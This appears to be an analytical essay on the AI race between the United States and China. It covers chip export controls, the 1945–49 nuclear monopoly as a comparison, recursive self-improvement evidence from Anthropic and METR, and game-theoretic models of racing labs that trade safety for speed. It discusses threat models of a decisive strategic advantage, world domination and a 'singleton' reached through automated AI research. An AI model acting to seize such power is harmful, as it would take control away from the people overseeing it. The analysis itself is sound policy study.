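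Anthropic's best evidence that compute matters is that executives at the leading Chinese labs name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. Some observers expect the shortage to force Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Anthropic answers that developers also need compute to discover better algorithms, because they find them by running experiments. An efficient method is also more useful to a company with more chips. Meta's study of R1 suggests that American companies learn quickly from Chinese innovations, so greater efficiency may not close the gap for long.

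Critics of the chip controls expect them to make China self-sufficient sooner. A Townhall article compares the controls with a law its author voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. According to the Cairo Review, the chip controls have likewise accelerated China's progress and cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

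The satellite case is a fair warning about losing customers, but foreign companies could build competitive satellites, while China still lacks the machines to make the best chips. Anthropic also points out that Beijing launched its major chip programmes years before the controls. Even so, the controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei's rising shipments fit that explanation.

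Both sides could be right, because controls might hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it has reason to accept that later risk in return for slowing China now. The Cairo Review notes that some supporters of the controls think a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, by which time China's industry would have made great progress. Anyone who expects slower AI progress than Anthropic does therefore has more reason to worry about the controls strengthening China's chip industry.

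The controls' effect on cooperation is also disputed. The Cairo Review argues that they block any international agreement on AI safety, because none can work without China. American blacklists also make it harder for Chinese researchers to attend the conferences where experts discuss AI safety. Anthropic, however, believes that a large American lead would improve the chances of productive talks. Washington's later steps towards an incident hotline with China suggest that controls do not rule out all cooperation. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than limits on AI development, and the controls may well have made such limits harder to negotiate.

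### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tried much harder to keep the atomic bomb to itself than it has with AI. It tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later.

In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the physics behind the atomic bomb and the main ways of producing the material for it, but withheld the weapon's design. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was far stricter. It gave a government commission control of the whole field and restricted information about atomic weapons, no matter who had produced it. Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also cut off Britain's access to this information, although Britain had helped build the bomb. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

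During the war, the United States and Britain also tried to control the raw material by setting up a joint trust to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet authorities found enough ore in occupied Germany, in Eastern Europe and at home.

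Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. Espionage therefore seems to have shortened the American monopoly by two or three years, but Soviet scientists and industry would have ended it anyway. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

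While the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, it offered to give it up on its own terms, in a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 with ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.

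The Baruch Plan is evidence that a large lead may not be enough to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union had a strong reason to refuse any deal that would have stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. A Chinese government two years behind in AI might see a proposal for joint limits in much the same way. Anthropic claims only that a lead would improve the prospects for engagement, but the weaker side may still prefer catching up to accepting the leader's terms.

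Knowledge also spread in a similar way in both cases. The explosions over Japan proved that the bomb worked, much as o1 proved that reasoning models worked, and no secrecy law could make that secret again. In both cases the leader then tried to restrict a physical input. Groves's mistake about uranium is a reason to be cautious about estimates of China's chip production, although uranium ore is found in many countries and only one company makes EUV machines.

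The comparison between the bomb and AI is weakest in how the product can be copied and sold. The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to make one, largely because it had to build the reactors and plants that produced plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model almost immediately on chips they already had. The American government owned its bombs and sold none of them, while AI companies pay for their chips by selling millions of customers access to their models. That access also makes distillation possible. Secrecy as strict as that of 1946 would cut off much of this revenue.

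A copied AI model may also be out of date within a year, while a copied bomb remained useful for decades. Chinese developers have to keep copying, and they need new chips every year to train competitive models of their own. Chip controls can therefore work even if some chips get through, as long as they keep China's supply growing more slowly than America's.

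## Could a short lead become a decisive one?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if the leader's AI began to speed up the leader's research before its rivals' AI sped up theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a strategic advantage "decisive" if it was enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder could then create what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

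*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay, proposes a definition of decisive advantage that is easier to apply. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. By this test, a weapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy, because a democracy would never use it.

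### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. The leader crosses a threshold: its AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of AI research.
2. The leader's research speeds up, because it can run many copies of this AI day and night.
3. The capability gap widens while the followers still rely mainly on human researchers.
4. The leader turns the gap into power, for example through new weapons, hacking or enormous wealth, before a follower can stop it.

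Any of these steps could fail on its own. For example, a country might have by far the best AI and still be unable to coerce a rival with nuclear weapons.

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than Bostrom's book. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an explosion is not certain. Machines could take over all AI research and still make slower and slower progress if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

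The speed of the change also affects how many developers go through it at the same time. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, some of Bostrom's contemporaries expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand. Such a program would need no long training, so it might go from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Language models do need it, and the essay predicts that their transition would take months or years at best. Several developers could then accelerate at once, with none far ahead.

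Researchers raised similar doubts soon after the book came out. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) noted that most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world until the AI itself becomes the main source. The rest of the world must therefore be advancing at a similar speed.

Another participant argued that a project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world, since it could overpower a few well-chosen targets or steal what others had made. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even if a team with a budget of a billion dollars became 10,000 times as productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets seized by force than to steal from others.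 But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could be decisive.

### Four months at ten times the speed

A short lead could produce a large gap. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and its research becomes ten times as fast when it crosses the threshold and stays that way. The follower continues at the ordinary speed and crosses the threshold four months later. By then the leader has made 40 months' worth of ordinary progress, which is about the time between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026).

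A lead of *L* months and a speed-up of *s* produce a gap of *s* × *L* months of ordinary progress. With a tenfold speed-up and a seven-month lead, the average American lead over China, the gap would be 70 months. But the lead in time stays at *L* months, because once the follower has the same speed-up, it needs only *L* months to reach the point where the leader was when the follower gained it. The leader has to use its advantage while the gap is open, or keep the follower from gaining the speed-up at all.

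The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Leader's speed after the threshold, with a four-month lead | Ordinary progress before the follower crosses |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 8 months |
| Ten times as fast | 40 months |
| Ten times as fast, 10% leaks | 21 months |
| Ten times as fast, 25% leaks | 12 months |
| Ten times as fast at first, halving every month | 19 months |
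| Ten times as fast at first, doubling every month | 150 months |

Leakage here means that the follower immediately gains a fixed share, *λ*, of the leader's extra progress. The follower then advances at 1 + *λ*(*s* − 1) times the ordinary speed and crosses the threshold sooner. The gap at that moment is

*sL* / (1 + *λ*(*s* − 1))

The gap can never exceed *L*/*λ*, however large *s* becomes. If a quarter of the extra progress leaks, a four-month lead can grow to at most 16 months, even if the leader's AI works a thousand times as fast. Secrecy can therefore matter more than speed. Followers in AI have many ways to learn from a leader.

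Diminishing returns make the wider gap temporary. Suppose the leader crosses the threshold four months before the follower. It works ten times as fast as usual in the first month, then five, two and a half, and one and a quarter times as fast in the next three, and afterwards returns to the ordinary speed. It is about 19 months ahead when the follower crosses. Over the next four months, the follower goes through the same speedup while the leader works at the ordinary speed, and the gap shrinks back to four months.

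A burst of progress can still be large without lasting. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an unsigned blog essay, describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In the calculation, progress keeps accelerating only if the feedback strength, *r*, is greater than 1. But even with *r* at 0.7, full automation of AI research produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year, without additional compute. At that average speed, a four-month lead would become a 14-month gap in progress.

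### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more compute. In their model, more capable AI adds to the research effort, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. Efficiency here refers to how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. The acceleration sustains itself if

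*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The terms have the following meanings:

- *r* is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on the ECI score, which they put at about 6.5. At that value, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

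With these numbers, *e* has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. If one more point increases research effort by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats.

The value of *e* is very uncertain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

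That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly increase. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. They call their calibration very rough, and they expect *e* to be rising.

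In a July note for METR (2026), two of the authors listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or compute. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The economy could strengthen the feedback, because better AI earns money that pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, but the simulation suggests that growth could accelerate greatly without machines first taking over most jobs.

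A leader might not notice when its AI research becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. The adapted number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and above 1 each improvement leads to larger ones. Just as an epidemic can start to grow while there are still few cases, AI research could cross this threshold before anyone can see it accelerate. Fast progress with another cause could also look like self-amplification, and a rival would find it even harder to tell the two apart from outside.

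### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how AI affects its own research. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. The fourfold estimate comes from a March poll of 130 research staff.

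Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was.

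Claude's judgement about what to do next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

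In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents ran almost an entire project themselves. They looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between the two models they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

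In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). It also found that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling.

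In an outside review, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think that growth in compute explained it.

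METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. In informal Slack polls, some employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, METR had already warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate.

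The same review had criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Such a speed-up now seems to have happened, even though Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, according to Diario Popular.

A speed-up of 1.9 would turn a four-month lead into less than eight months of ordinary progress. Across METR's whole range, the lead would be worth five to 12 months. That is a useful advantage, but far less than the 40 months in the invented example. Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

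Public rankings do not show any company widening its lead either. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Anthropic's faster research had given it a rapidly growing advantage, we would expect it to stay well ahead of Google. A company could still have a larger lead in models it has not released.

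### Limits of compute, experiments and the physical world

Even very capable automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of experiments needed grows in proportion to the number of ideas, adding automated researchers will eventually only lengthen the wait for chips. Economists have not yet established how well extra research labour can substitute for extra experiments.

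AI may also improve only some of the algorithms a developer needs. Suppose a training process has two parts, and each uses half of the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one part, the process would still need half as much as before, so it would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part.

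At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this sort of friction will make progress more linear than exponential. As a developer adds agents and compute, more of their work is lost or repeated.

A shortage of compute would affect companies and countries differently. The leading American developers can all obtain a great deal of compute, so a shortage might prevent any of them from getting far ahead of the others. China has much less, so its developers might cross the threshold but still be unable to run enough automated researchers to catch up. The feedback could then widen the American lead over China while leaving the race between American companies close. The United States would also need to keep building data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues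 mention that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects there in the first three months of 2026.

Faster progress in AI research does not necessarily speed up progress elsewhere. Coding and mathematics suit automated research because a computer can check the answers quickly. Testing something in a factory, a clinical trial or a military exercise takes longer. Anthropic also expects that even AI capable of building its own successors would not immediately change industrial production. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter essay, argues that obstacles to deployment are structural, so faster model development will not remove them. A leader could therefore have superhuman AI researchers for months before they had much effect in the physical world.

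### Gradual progress and secret inventions

A leader might gain a decisive advantage even without an intelligence explosion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo gave a more than 30% chance that a single AI project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage.

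Kokotajlo's evidence is how quickly weapons became obsolete. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. An air force would easily defeat planes from 30 years earlier. He argues that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If history runs 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months would be.

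A project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader makes six inventions a year, its closest rival makes five, and both keep them secret. The other projects together make 50 a year and publish them. After three years, the leader can use 168 inventions, its rival 165, and the others 150. The leader can use the most inventions, although it made only about a tenth of them. Its lead over the rival grows by just one invention a year, but Kokotajlo adds that a project with more inventions should also invent faster.

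Kokotajlo does not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as fast, because people and institutions will stay much the same. England failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thinks a whole economy leaks more than a single AI project does. He also answers the objection that weaker projects would form a coalition, arguing that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so it would be harder for projects to share research than it is for countries to trade.

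One of his calculations overstates how much a short lead is worth. He compares a lead that has shrunk to six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal five to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years, and at least 90 times as fast for four months to do so.

Kokotajlo also assumed that the leading projects would "go quiet" and live on investors' money for about five years. In 2026 they depend on customers, and they release new models every few months, which helps followers learn from them. But they keep some of what they know secret. According to ETV Bharat, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals from METR's report partly by saying the details could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

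### From better AI to military power

In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would leave other countries' armed forces hopelessly outdated within years.

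Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

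For one to three years to equal 20 to 30, military technology would have to advance roughly seven to 30 times as fast as usual. The coalition had also mass-produced its guided weapons and night sights and trained its soldiers to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robots until factories can make billions of drones. But those factories would take time to build, and a lead of a few months might end before they had produced much. He therefore suggests that the first superintelligences could disable an enemy's forces by hacking, with only a limited number of drones.

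Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that an attacker facing a nuclear power would have to prevent retaliation or survive it. Aschenbrenner believes that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could stop any remaining missiles. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. A government could rarely test the whole plan in realistic conditions without revealing it.

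The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, longer than the 40 months of progress in the example above, but the United States did not come to rule the world. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its forces. In the reading group, one participant thought such an attack could have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A democracy may also be unwilling to use its advantage even when it could. The essay quotes President Eisenhower's later remark that there "aren't enough bulldozers" to clear away the bodies after a nuclear war.

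A rival close behind may also be able to protect itself before it can match the leader. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that dominance depends on the gap between competitors, so a superintelligent AI could not necessarily defeat others that are almost as capable. Turning a breakthrough into power also takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945. Meanwhile, rivals need only enough technology to resist, not to dominate, and Wu expects them to develop it sooner.

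This is a good reason to doubt that a leader eight months ahead could defeat everyone else. It is a weaker reason if the lead is several years. Defence also isn't always faster than attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive programme, more than people could quickly repair. An attacker with the same list would have needed only a few that hadn't yet been repaired.

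### Lasting economic dominance

A leader might become dominant through wealth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, studies when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would make a country permanently richer than its rival. The paper calls an advantage decisive when the economic gap keeps widening and the follower becomes less and less able to close it.

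The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each with its own AI capability, use of AI in the economy, and supply of compute. The lead can compound in three ways. AI can speed up AI research, as in Bostrom's argument. Wide use can produce data that improves the AI models, which leads to wider use. The leader can also spend its higher income on more compute, which improves its AI and raises its income further. But technology also spreads to the follower, and neither bloc can build new infrastructure instantly.

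An article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* summarises the results of running the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. It counts an advantage as decisive once the leader's income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. Between 40% and 60% of the runs reached that point, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly the blocs could adjust their investment. Nobody knows how likely each combination of assumptions is, so these percentages do not give the probability of a decisive advantage.

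AI that improved AI research played a part in 96% of the runs that ended in dominance. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached dominance without it, nearly all of them through investment in compute. Data from wide use was almost never enough on its own. The median time to dominance was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, although some runs with it took only three. An economic lead of a few months would therefore usually take years to become decisive.

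The follower can use that time to respond. In one test, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted the leader's compute once the leader's income was five times the follower's. This prevented dominance in over 90% of the runs that depended on accumulated investment, but in only 12% of those with self-improving AI. A weak early response worked better than a strong later one. Followers therefore have reason to act before they are sure the lead is growing, especially if they suspect AI is speeding up the leader's research.

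The model covers income but leaves out military power, alliances and third countries. It also treats each bloc as one actor, although in the United States several companies would earn the money and compete over how to spend it. The article concludes that China could gain a lasting advantage by using AI on a large scale and building more infrastructure, even with second-best models, so American controls that only keep China's models behind might not be enough.

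## Does competition for the lead reduce safety?

A follower that fears a rival's decisive lead has a reason to hurry, and so does a leader that fears losing its place. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when this hurry makes a disaster more likely, using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. The numbers in the models are mostly assumptions, so the models help to compare situations but cannot forecast the risk of a real race.

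### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

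score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

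The value of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which seldom makes up for a lack of skill if capabilities range from 0 to 10. But if capabilities hardly differ, that point decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by a margin *Δ*. The follower has two options:

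- It can concede. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. That is then its chance of success, so it expects *s* − *Δ*.

Overtaking does not pay as long as *s* − *Δ* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake:

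*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

The leader is therefore safer when its margin is large and when teams mind losing less. Strictly, the limit depends on how much the follower dislikes losing, but every team in the model has the same enmity.

For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, the margin is 0.4. With *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%. With *e* = 1 and a margin of only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

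This supports the common claim that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. But *Δ* measures a gap in capability, not a lead in months. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, and in this model a leader that close to its rival would have almost no room for precautions.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

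*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the equilibrium is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 behave very differently in the three cases when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60%.

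Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, still with *μ* = 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader that sees another team close behind takes fewer precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. There are exceptions, such as when there are two teams and both *μ* and *e* are 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know every team's.

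*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a newer model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In the model, two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's system gets ahead of that knowledge. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

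The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's caution or haste. Information only helps them judge how much risk they need to take. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so their situation is more like Fudenberg and Koh's game. The older finding is therefore a poor argument for keeping capabilities secret, though it may still apply to a final sprint in which nobody expects another chance.

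### More rivals and a bigger prize

Adding teams usually raises the danger in Armstrong's model, as the table shows. But it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

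*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

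Suppose, for illustration, that a firm gains 10 from winning safely, that every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and that whoever wins has a 30% chance of causing one. The winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −0.3 × 30 = −9. If it stays in with a one-in-four chance of winning, it can expect 0.25 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −7.25, so it stays in, provided its own participation adds little to the danger.

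Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This would conflict with ordinary competition policy and concentrate power in fewer companies.

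In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. All of the labs would lose everything in a catastrophe, but reaching the end of the period early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

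Delay gives safety research more time, so it reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together). A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which labs discount future income, *κ* measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the threshold would be only 0.0025. The rule would be based on the danger to all the labs, whereas a lab deciding alone considers only a third of the danger it adds. The rule also would not reward speed, since some lab gets the prize in any case.

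| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a head start worth half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. Gan took the 75% for three racing labs from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the chance for racing labs were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

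The result for the number of labs also depends on how much danger each new lab brings. The table assumes that adding a lab does not change the total danger if labs keep the same research share. If every lab instead adds its own danger, labs may respond to a new competitor by doing less research, but the total risk still rose with each lab added, up to the five that Gan tested.

The value of winning has a more consistent effect. In Armstrong's model, teams take fewer precautions when there is more enmity, which measures how much better it is to win than to lose. In Gan's model, a more valuable head start leads to faster research. If AI companies believe that a short lead could become decisive, that belief could make them less careful, even if it is wrong.

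### Releasing a model too early

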